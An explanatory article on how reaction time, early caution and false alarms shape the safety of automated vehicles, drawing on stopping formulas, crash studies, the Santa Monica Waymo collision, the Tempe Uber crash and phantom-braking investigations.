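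That remaining distance comes from uncertainty about how hard the rear car will brake, which better sensors don't reduce. If engineers could guarantee that the rear car would also brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap for the 0.2-second machine would fall from 31 metres to 5. Reaction time would then matter again, since the 0.02-second machine could follow at half a metre.

The gap of 73 metres is also longer than most drivers leave. At 20 metres per second it takes 3.7 seconds to cover, compared with the two seconds that many driving instructors recommend. Drivers usually avoid crashing with smaller gaps partly because the car ahead rarely brakes as hard as it can, and because nobody normally accelerates towards a braking car. The rule allows for both hard braking ahead and acceleration behind because, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains, it places no restriction on what the rear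 car does during the reaction time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the rule's parameter values for the industry to settle with regulators, and those choices can change the safe gap by more than a new camera would.

### Robots that share space with workers

Factory engineers use a similar calculation to decide when a robot arm must stop for an approaching person. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016 for robots working near people. In 2025 the organisation brought the specification's requirements into its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, whose second part covers complete robot installations. Under the method called speed and separation monitoring, the robot must always be at least this far from the person:

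**S = h(t + s) + rt + D + C + Y + Z**

In this formula, h is the person's speed towards the robot, r is the robot's speed towards the person, t is the time the system takes to react, and s is the time the robot then takes to stop. D is the distance the robot covers while stopping. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, while Y and Z allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The person's speed is multiplied by t + s because the person may not notice the robot and may keep walking until it has stopped.

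Duarte, Polito and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration of real-time event camera to collaborative robot communication*, measured a delay that can be used as t. An event camera recorded a motor-driven hand waving back and forth while a robot arm copied the movement with a delay of 110 milliseconds. Collecting the events, processing them and generating a command took about 19 milliseconds of that. Most of the delay came from the robot's control box.

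Suppose that a person walks towards such an arm at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption in these calculations, and the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. Suppose also that the arm takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and that C is 0.2 metres, Y is 0.1 and Z is 0.01. Then

**S = 1.6 × 0.41 + 1 × 0.11 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.23 metres**

Cutting the reaction time from 110 milliseconds to 10 reduces the distance to 0.97 metres. Halving the arm's speed, while keeping the braking force and the original reaction time, reduces it to 0.82 metres. A slower arm takes longer to do each job, so a factory may still prefer to pay for the faster reaction.

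The 110-millisecond figure is only a rough guide, because copying a hand is a different task from stopping for a person. An event camera could also lose track of a worker who stood still beside the arm, so the system would need a second kind of sensor.

### What automatic emergency braking has prevented

These formulas show what a faster reaction could do. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when it predicts a collision, has the longest record on the road.

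In *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars that had these optional systems with those of the same models without them. Cars that only warned the driver hit the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often. Cars that also braked automatically hit the vehicle ahead 50 per cent less often, and had 56 per cent fewer such crashes with injuries. These figures exclude crashes in which another vehicle hit the equipped car from behind.

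The difference between 27 and 50 per cent is probably the closest thing to a road test of reaction time. After a warning, the driver still has to understand it and move a foot, and automatic braking removes both steps. But automatic braking also works when the driver ignores the warning or is asleep, so not all of the gain comes from speed. Drivers who paid for the optional equipment may also have been more careful to begin with, although Cicchino adjusted for characteristics such as age and sex.

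Brian Fildes and colleagues found a similar result with a different method in *Effectiveness of Low Speed Autonomous Emergency Braking in Real-World Rear-End Crashes* (2015). They pooled data from several countries, and to gauge how much each kind of car was on the road, they counted the cars that other vehicles had struck from behind. They estimated that systems that worked only at low speed reduced rear-end crashes by 38 per cent.

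Automatic braking works slightly better in newer cars. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which car makers share equipment records with the US government, matched those records with police crash reports. In its 2025 results, automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. About half of these crashes still happen, despite years of improvement in sensors and computers.

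Pedestrians have benefited less. The same partnership found only a 9 per cent reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users. Cicchino's *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022) put the reduction in pedestrian crashes at 27 per cent, but found no sign of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more, or when the car was turning. In these conditions the sensors may detect the pedestrian late or not at all, and a quick computer can't make up for that. The American Automobile Association found similar limits on a test track in 2019, where in 89 per cent of runs, cars travelling at 20 miles per hour hit a child-sized dummy that darted out from between two parked cars.

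In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Under the rule as published, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead from speeds up to 62 miles per hour (100 kilometres per hour), and must detect pedestrians by day and night. At 8 m/s², braking alone from that speed takes 48 metres, so the system must identify the danger from at least that far away. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large car makers, told the agency that existing technology could not reliably meet the requirement, and challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

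### Robotaxi crash rates

Automatic braking helps a human driver in an emergency, while a robotaxi does all of the driving. Waymo runs the largest American robotaxi service. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee in February, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña (2026), reported that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. By the company's calculations, they had about a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries or deaths as human drivers over the same distance. They had about a fifth as many crashes with any injury and about a twelfth as many that injured a pedestrian.

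Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets but not motorways, and Peña told the senators that the comparison covers the same cities and conditions. Peña also cited a study of Waymo's first 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. It found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human-driven vehicles. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports.

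The human figures are harder to establish because drivers never report many minor crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report most of its own to the regulator. Researchers therefore add an estimate of the unreported crashes to the human figure, and a wrong estimate would distort the comparison. This matters less for serious injuries, which rarely go unreported.

The average also includes drunk, exhausted and speeding drivers, and many people in older cars. Beating it benefits the public, since those drivers are on the road, but does not show whether a robotaxi drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The Swiss Re comparison partly answers that question because it included human-driven vehicles with driver assistance.

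Even 200 million miles are too few to compare deaths. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would have two or three over that distance, and chance alone could make the number much higher or lower. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car with a small chance p of a fatal accident in each hour still has at least a 13 per cent chance of getting through 1/p hours without one. When p is very small, the chance is about 37 per cent. They thought society would accept only machines that were a thousand times safer than people, which would take some 30 billion miles to demonstrate. They also argued that the count must start again whenever the software changes. Few regulators demand a thousandfold improvement, but the objection about software applies to any record that spans several versions.

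A bigger problem for the argument from speed is that crash rates don't show why a robotaxi crashes less. It reacts quickly, but it also monitors all directions at once, is never drunk and generally keeps to the speed limit. In a simulation reported in Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), the company's software prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre. Reaction speed made no difference in those cases because no emergency arose. In one, the software slowed down early to let the vehicle in front turn left.

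Some figures in this debate measure people and machines together. The insurer Lemonade halved its rates for Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after examining the car maker's data, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). Drivers must still watch the road in the version that Tesla sells to private owners, so any crashes they prevented improve the software's record.

### Comparing a machine with an attentive driver

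Engineers judge a machine's response to a single emergency by comparing it with a simulation of what a good driver would have done. Waymo calls its model NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict." The simulated driver brakes or swerves after a reaction time fitted to recordings of human drivers.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo compares its software with the NIEON model of a human driver. Both are placed in the same dangerous situations, each of which begins when another road user does something surprising. For each situation, Waymo simulates the human driver three times, once braking, once swerving left and once swerving right, and keeps the best result, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing which would work. The software has to do at least as well as the model across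 groups of similar situations, but not necessarily in each one.

The NIEON driver is a demanding benchmark that no real person meets, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, it prevented 84 per cent of the risk of serious injury when responding to someone else's mistake. Waymo's software prevented 93 per cent, according to a related study by the company's John Scanlon and colleagues (2022). Most of the benefit in these simulations therefore came from sober attention alone.

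Kusano and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Applying the model to some situations takes expert judgement. The library of situations is not weighted by how often each occurs, so the results cannot be used to predict a crash rate. The method leaves equipment failures to other tests. Most important for what follows, it covers only how a car responds once a conflict has begun.

United Nations Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. Its first version applied only up to 60 kilometres per hour and did not allow lane changes. The regulation uses the simulated performance of a "skilled and attentive human driver" to separate collisions that a system should prevent from those it could not, according to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024).

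*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the values for one version of this driver, known as the fuzzy safety model. The driver reacts in 0.75 seconds, brakes at 4 m/s² if the danger is moderate or at up to 6 m/s² if it is severe, and tries to keep at least 2 metres from the other car. The brakes take nearly half a second to reach full force. From 60 kilometres per hour, such a driver would need about 40 metres to stop. The reaction time matches Green's figure for people who already know they will have to brake, so the model driver is quicker than most people would be when another car cuts in without warning.

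Unlike NIEON, the fuzzy model allows for some defensive driving. It brakes gently at an early stage to avoid harsh braking later, as *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) explains. But it responds only to a vehicle that is already in view, and for a cut-in only after that vehicle has begun to move across. Regulation 157 also has a separate test for cut-ins, based on the time to collision, meaning the seconds until impact if neither car changes speed. The system must avoid a crash if that time is longer than

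**v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds**

where v is the difference in speed between the two cars. This is the earlier condition for stopping in time, rearranged, with braking at 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the system must cope with any warning longer than about 1.2 seconds. A machine that reacted in a hundredth of a second could cope with 0.84.

### The collision in Santa Monica

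On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest official account is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The NTSB investigates serious accidents but does not regulate vehicles.

At about 8:30 am, the car dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, turned left and drove north with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 miles per hour (27 kilometres per hour), braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan, who became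 involved only after the collision, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 miles per hour before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. An impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. Peña told the Senate committee that the company believed it had "mitigated harm" (The Washington Times, 2026).

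The estimate is plausible, and may even favour the human driver. If the car and the model driver both brake at a constant 8 m/s², the difference between impact speeds of 6 and 14 miles per hour corresponds to about 2 metres, or a delay of about a quarter of a second. Many real drivers would take longer to react. If the car reacted in well under a second, a driver who needed 1.5 seconds would have hit the girl at the full 17 miles per hour. So the car's quick reaction after she came into view probably spared her a worse injury.

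Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long worked on the safety of self-driving cars, thinks that this is the wrong comparison. In Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*

The objection is that NIEON begins only when the child becomes visible, and ignores whether the car should already have been more cautious. Koopman points out that children often step out from between stopped cars at school drop-off time, and that a careful and competent driver would already have slowed down. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes the dispute as a choice between two benchmarks, a human driver who is always attentive and one who also adjusts to the setting.

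NHTSA is investigating the same point. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the case on 28 January, lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency wants to know whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" there, how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at busy times, and whether they keep to the speed limits. It later asked how the company maps school zones and how its cars recognise children and groups of children. The answer spaces are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

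It is unclear whether the car exceeded the speed limit before the collision. According to the NTSB, the collision happened in a school zone with a limit of 25 miles per hour, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably going faster than 15 miles per hour moments earlier. That is possible, but the car had just turned out of a junction and may still have been gaining speed. If it began to respond about 5 metres before the impact, an acceleration of less than 1 m/s² would have taken it from 15 miles per hour at the boundary to 17 by that point. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no speed at the boundary.

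However, a small difference in speed could have mattered a great deal. Braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo car slowed from 17 miles per hour to 6, so the square fell from 289 to 36, a drop of 253. At 15 miles per hour the square is 225, so the car would have stopped before it reached the girl. This calculation is rough, because the published speeds are rounded and real brakes take a moment to reach full force. But she had also crossed most of the car's path when it hit her, and a slower car would have given her longer to get clear.

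Neither agency has published a finding on whether the car should have been going slower, and the NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause. Police said the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may matter for legal blame, but it doesn't settle whether the car should have been going slower, since drivers are expected to slow down near schools partly because children cross in the wrong place.

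### Slowing down before the hazard appears

A quick reaction and early caution both reduce the chance of hitting someone, but they depend on different abilities. To react, a car has to detect what is there, while early caution requires it to recognise from parked cars, the time of day or a crossing guard that something may be about to appear.

Among human drivers, the second ability can outweigh the first. Older drivers have slower reflexes than young drivers but much better safety records, Koopman told Axios. The comparison is loose, because young drivers also take more risks and have less practice, but it does show that quick reflexes alone don't make a driver safe.

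Drivers have very little time to react when something blocks their view of another vehicle. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) simulated 80 collisions between vehicles that were initially hidden from each other, nearly all of them involving a left turn across oncoming traffic. The vehicles collided 0.5 to 3 seconds after coming into view, with an average of 1.65 seconds. Drivers typically take 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to respond, which leaves them 0.15 to 0.35 seconds to brake or swerve in the average case. A machine that responds in 0.2 seconds would have about 1.45 seconds, and braking hard for that long reduces a car's speed by more than 40 kilometres per hour. When the collision comes after only half a second, the machine would have 0.3 seconds, which is no more than a human driver can have in the average case.

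A faster reaction raises the speed at which a car can safely pass a blocked view. Suppose a child could step out 5 metres ahead and the car can brake at 8 m/s². By the stopping formula, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop in time from at most 11 km/h. A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds can stop from 27 km/h, and one that reacts in 0.02 seconds from 32 km/h. But the faster reaction prevents a crash only if the machine is already driving slowly enough to allow for somebody hidden 5 metres away. If it drives at 40 km/h because the road looks empty, it will hit the child at about 24 km/h even with an instant reaction.

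People can supply some of this caution long before the car sets off. An engineer can cap a fleet's speed on streets around a school during drop-off hours without watching each journey, and a company can route empty cars elsewhere. Somebody then has to check that the cars follow these instructions. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limits in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner's evidence included three links to video footage, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

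## Quick reactions and correct decisions

Cameras and radars give software uncertain evidence, but the stopping formulas assume that a machine recognises a hazard as soon as it becomes visible. A dark patch on the road may be a shadow or a lost tyre, and the software can brake at once or wait for more evidence. Braking at once saves distance if the patch is a tyre, but if it is a shadow, the car has braked unnecessarily and may be hit from behind.

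### Speed and false alarms

Suppose a detector checks 30 pictures a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one picture in 10,000. It checks 108,000 pictures an hour, so a car that braked at every detection would brake unnecessarily about 11 times an hour. If emergencies happened once in 1,000 hours of driving, the car would have nearly 11,000 false alarms for each emergency.

Engineers can require three detections in a row before the car brakes. If errors in different pictures are independent, like separate throws of a die, the chance that any three pictures in a row are all wrong is

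**(1/10,000)³ = 1 in 1,000,000,000,000**

and the car brakes for nothing about once in 9 million hours. The third picture comes two intervals after the first, so the rule adds 67 milliseconds, or 1.3 metres at 20 metres per second. It can also add more than that. If the detector finds a real pedestrian in 90 per cent of pictures, it finds the pedestrian in all of the first three only 73 per cent of the time, and otherwise the brakes come on later still.

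The three-picture rule would be well worth the delay if errors were independent, but real errors rarely are. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one picture usually looks like one in the next, because neither the shadow nor the software has changed. Suppose that each false detection has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The 11 false pictures an hour then come in about one run an hour, averaging ten pictures, and 81 per cent of runs last for three pictures or more. The rule therefore reduces false braking only from 1.08 times an hour to 0.87. To reduce it to once in 1,000 hours, engineers would have to require 68 detections in a row. That takes more than two seconds, during which the car travels 45 metres.

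Even with a faster camera, the software has to wait until the misleading evidence has passed. A camera that takes 300 pictures a second can take three in less than 7 milliseconds, but a shadow that misleads the software for a third of a second will do so in 100 pictures, compared with ten at 30 pictures a second.

Some misleading evidence never goes away. In vindecoder.site's *2021 Honda Accord Complaint* (2026), a copy of a complaint to NHTSA, the owner says the car brakes suddenly at two bridges that cast dark shadows on the road, and that another car once nearly hit it from behind.

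How sure the software should be before it brakes depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, M the harm that braking now would prevent if it is, and F the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice on average when

**p > F/(F + M)**

If M is 99 times as large as F, the car should brake once its estimate of p exceeds 1 per cent. A motorcyclist close behind raises F, so the threshold should be higher. Waiting improves the estimate but reduces M, because braking later prevents less harm.

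### The Tempe crash

Uber's engineers faced this choice when they designed a self-driving test car, and chose to wait. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the fullest account, reconstructs what the software registered as the car approached at about 45 miles per hour (72 kilometres per hour), the speed limit.

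| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
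| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no record of her steady movement from left to right. When a classification lasted long enough to build a new record, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Its design also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

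At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as needing braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber told the NTSB it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

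After that second, the car would brake if braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the collision, and the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The car covered about 19 of its last 22 metres during the one-second delay. Police found that it could brake at an average of 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate, a car travelling at 43 miles per hour needs 21 metres to stop, so full braking 1.2 seconds before impact might just have stopped it in time, though real brakes take a moment to reach full force. Removing only the delay would have helped much less, because Uber also limited how quickly braking force could build up, and the car would still have hit her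 at about 35 miles per hour.

#### The operator

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34 per cent of the time, and she looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her final glance began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that nobody had touched it during that period.

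Four days later, at the same time of night, a police officer driving the same car could see a stand-in with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The car had been about 350 feet (107 metres) from the woman when its radar first detected her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 55 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour. At that speed a car covers 55 metres in about 2.8 seconds, so the driver could have taken nearly 3 of the 5.6 seconds to notice her and still stopped in time. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was truly imminent, so an operator could not have used all of that time, but the error still unfolded slowly enough for a person to catch it.

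The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and described the long glances away as a typical effect of complacency about automation. It also blamed Uber, which had used two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it reduced the crew to one so that it could run more cars. Uber filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its reviews found 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, and it dismissed nine of them. The NTSB listed two further factors, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

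#### What faster sensing would have changed

Within Uber's braking limits, a car travelling at 44 miles per hour needed about 41 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, 0.9 seconds too late to stop, after tracking the woman for 4.4 seconds. A sensor 50 milliseconds quicker would have first detected her 5.65 seconds before impact instead of 5.6. It would not have made up the 0.9 seconds, because the software would still have discarded her earlier positions and predicted the wrong path. If the software had registered the emergency 50 milliseconds earlier, the one-second delay would also have started and ended 50 milliseconds earlier.

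Uber later simulated the crash with software that kept an object's past positions when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block. In the simulation, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. The correct classification came more than a second after the first, wrong one, but still left ample time to brake.

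Volvo simulated what its automatic emergency braking would have done. Uber had switched that system off during automated driving because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo's system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car would have slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

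Uber removed the delay after the crash and reported no rise in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop, so this result is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur at 45.

### Unexpected braking in production cars

Cars on sale to the public also brake for things that aren't there. NHTSA investigated 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022 over reports of sudden slowing under cruise control or driver assistance, often called phantom braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency received 1,182 complaints and Tesla supplied 25,731 reports. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, which could be anything from mild slowing to emergency braking. Many reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator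 to override the car, and NHTSA found no crashes.

The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 that addressed the problem, but the counts partly reflect publicity, since some peaks in complaints followed recalls and news coverage. NHTSA added that closing the case did not mean there was no defect.

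Honda's cases concern automatic emergency braking, which brakes harder than cruise control normally does. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 1.7 million CR-V and Accord cars based on 278 complaints (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*). By April 2024, it had 1,294 complaints and had moved the case up to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. After including Honda's own records and removing duplicates, the agency counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the fault or had told them the braking was normal.

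A second case covers about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles. NHTSA escalated it in January 2025 in *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, which lists 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries.

Owners' complaints are allegations, and a driver who missed a real hazard may think the car braked for nothing. Automatic emergency braking prevents about half of front-to-rear crashes, so switching it off would probably do more harm than the false alarms.

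### Drivers behind a car that brakes quickly

Early braking helps whoever is in front of the car, but it can surprise the driver behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, when a child runs out ahead of them. If people are driving both cars and both see the child, they may start braking at about the same time, and the gap stays roughly the same. If a machine is driving the front car, it brakes after 0.2 seconds. The driver behind takes about 1.25 seconds to respond to its brake lights, by Green's estimate, and travels 25 metres at full speed in that time. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the rear car needs 5 more metres to stop safely and hits the front car at about 32 kilometres per hour.

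The rear driver is following too closely, at half the usual two-second gap. But many people drive like that, and they normally avoid a crash partly because they can see what the driver ahead is about to brake for. When a machine brakes for a shadow, the driver behind has no such warning, and the braking protects nobody. People in the front car are also at risk. In the 2,273 two-vehicle rear-end crashes examined in *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026), injuries were more common in the struck vehicle.

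Two robotaxi companies have recalled software that braked because of traffic behind the car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covered all 1,194 of the company's cars, which could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached quickly from behind, for instance because the software mispredicted that road user's path. Unneeded braking makes a collision more likely when somebody is already too close. The investigation began with three rear-end collisions. A safety driver was at the wheel each time, but a safety driver can do very little once the car has braked.

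NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) counted 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise cars, some of them justified, and found the cars had contributed to ten crashes. Four of the crashes injured someone outside a car, such as a cyclist. Cruise disagreed with the agency's conclusion and said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers.

Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles because they could brake hard when a motorcyclist approached fast from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk, according to NHTSA (2025). NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) linked the braking to four collisions, three of which involved injuries. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision".

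#### How often automated cars are hit from behind

Rear-end collisions make up a large share of automated cars' crashes. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents the company recorded in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. Among 322 automated-vehicle crashes in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025), 33 per cent were rear-end crashes in which the vehicle in front had stopped, and another 11 per cent were ones in which it was slowing down.

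Automated cars can be hit from behind less often than other cars even when these crashes make up a larger share of their total. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 20 of them. If an automated fleet has 32 crashes over the same distance and is hit from behind in 12, the share is 38 per cent instead of 20, but the fleet is hit from behind 40 per cent less often.

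Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found similar reductions for Waymo in *Rise of the machines*. They compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024, excluding motorways. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. They hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40 per cent less often. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes people would have reported, and the results cover only one company because others don't publish their mileage.

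Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared how often cars hit others and were hit, which does not require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars from several companies, the automated car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking could exaggerate this difference by causing more drivers to hit automated cars, so Jang checked how often the cars were stationary at impact. Automated cars were stationary in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars, and Jang took this as a sign that braking style was not distorting the result. This check is weak because a car hit while braking hard is still moving.

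Waymo's lower rate is better evidence that a machine can react quickly without being hit more often than a person. Braking may still cause some of these crashes, since the cars might be hit even less often if they braked more gently.

### Using the extra time for a better decision

One counterargument is that a faster sensor gives software more time to decide. A machine that detects a hazard sooner can check it again or start by braking gently, so it should be able to miss fewer hazards and react to fewer false alarms.

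The reply is convincing when a machine replaces a surprised driver. If something blocks the road 55 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds has 25 metres left and must brake at 8 m/s². A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds has 51 metres left and can stop by braking at 3.9 m/s², which is much easier on the driver behind. Alternatively, it can use the 1.3 seconds it saves to collect 39 more pictures, then brake as hard as the person would have done. Making the machine's reaction ten times faster would save only another 0.18 seconds, enough for five more pictures.

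More time improves a decision if later evidence can correct earlier evidence. A shape that is faint at 80 metres may be clear at 60, and a pedestrian who pauses at the kerb may step back. A second kind of sensor can also help, because a shadow that misleads a camera does not return a radar echo. Some of the complaints and field data about Tesla's phantom braking matched the timing of the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, according to NHTSA, although that does not prove the switch caused the braking.

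When a hazard first appears within the stopping distance, a vehicle has no time to check before it brakes. The girl in Santa Monica came out from between two vehicles only metres ahead of the Waymo car, and every tenth of a second spent checking would have made the impact harder.

Extra time is also of little use when the software's design is wrong. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software had more than four seconds of sensor data but misclassified it, and it had no rule for predicting that somebody might cross there. Its goal was also wrong, because it was designed to avoid collisions within set braking limits but not to reduce the severity of those it could not avoid. Faster sensors would have supplied more data to the same design. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and its engineers changed the classification, the prediction and the braking goal before the cars returned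 nine months later.

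## Intersections without traffic lights

Engineers have been designing intersections without traffic lights for more than twenty years. Approaching cars would book a time slot by radio, adjust their speed and drive through without stopping. Computers would time cars from every direction to pass just clear of each other. A car that brakes for a shadow on an open road mainly endangers whoever is behind it, but in the middle of such an intersection, another car may also hit it from the side.

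Traffic lights suit human drivers, who cannot judge gaps between fast crossing cars to a fraction of a second. The lights hold back one stream of traffic while another goes, and leave time between greens for slow or impatient drivers to clear the intersection. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, set out the best-known alternative. In their system, each intersection has an intersection manager, a computer that grants or refuses reservations. A reservation allows one vehicle to occupy specific parts of the intersection at specific times. Dresner and Stone compare this to booking a hotel room, where guests say when they will arrive and how much space they need, and don't have to know how the hotel allocates its rooms.

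### How a car books its crossing

1. **Request.** The approaching car sends its expected arrival time and speed, the direction in which it wants to leave, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
2. **Simulated path.** The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them in small time steps. It first tries a path on which the car accelerates as hard as it can, and then one at constant speed.
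3. **Confirmation or refusal.** If both paths need a tile at a moment when another car has reserved it, the manager refuses. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which includes the exit lane and when the car may accelerate.
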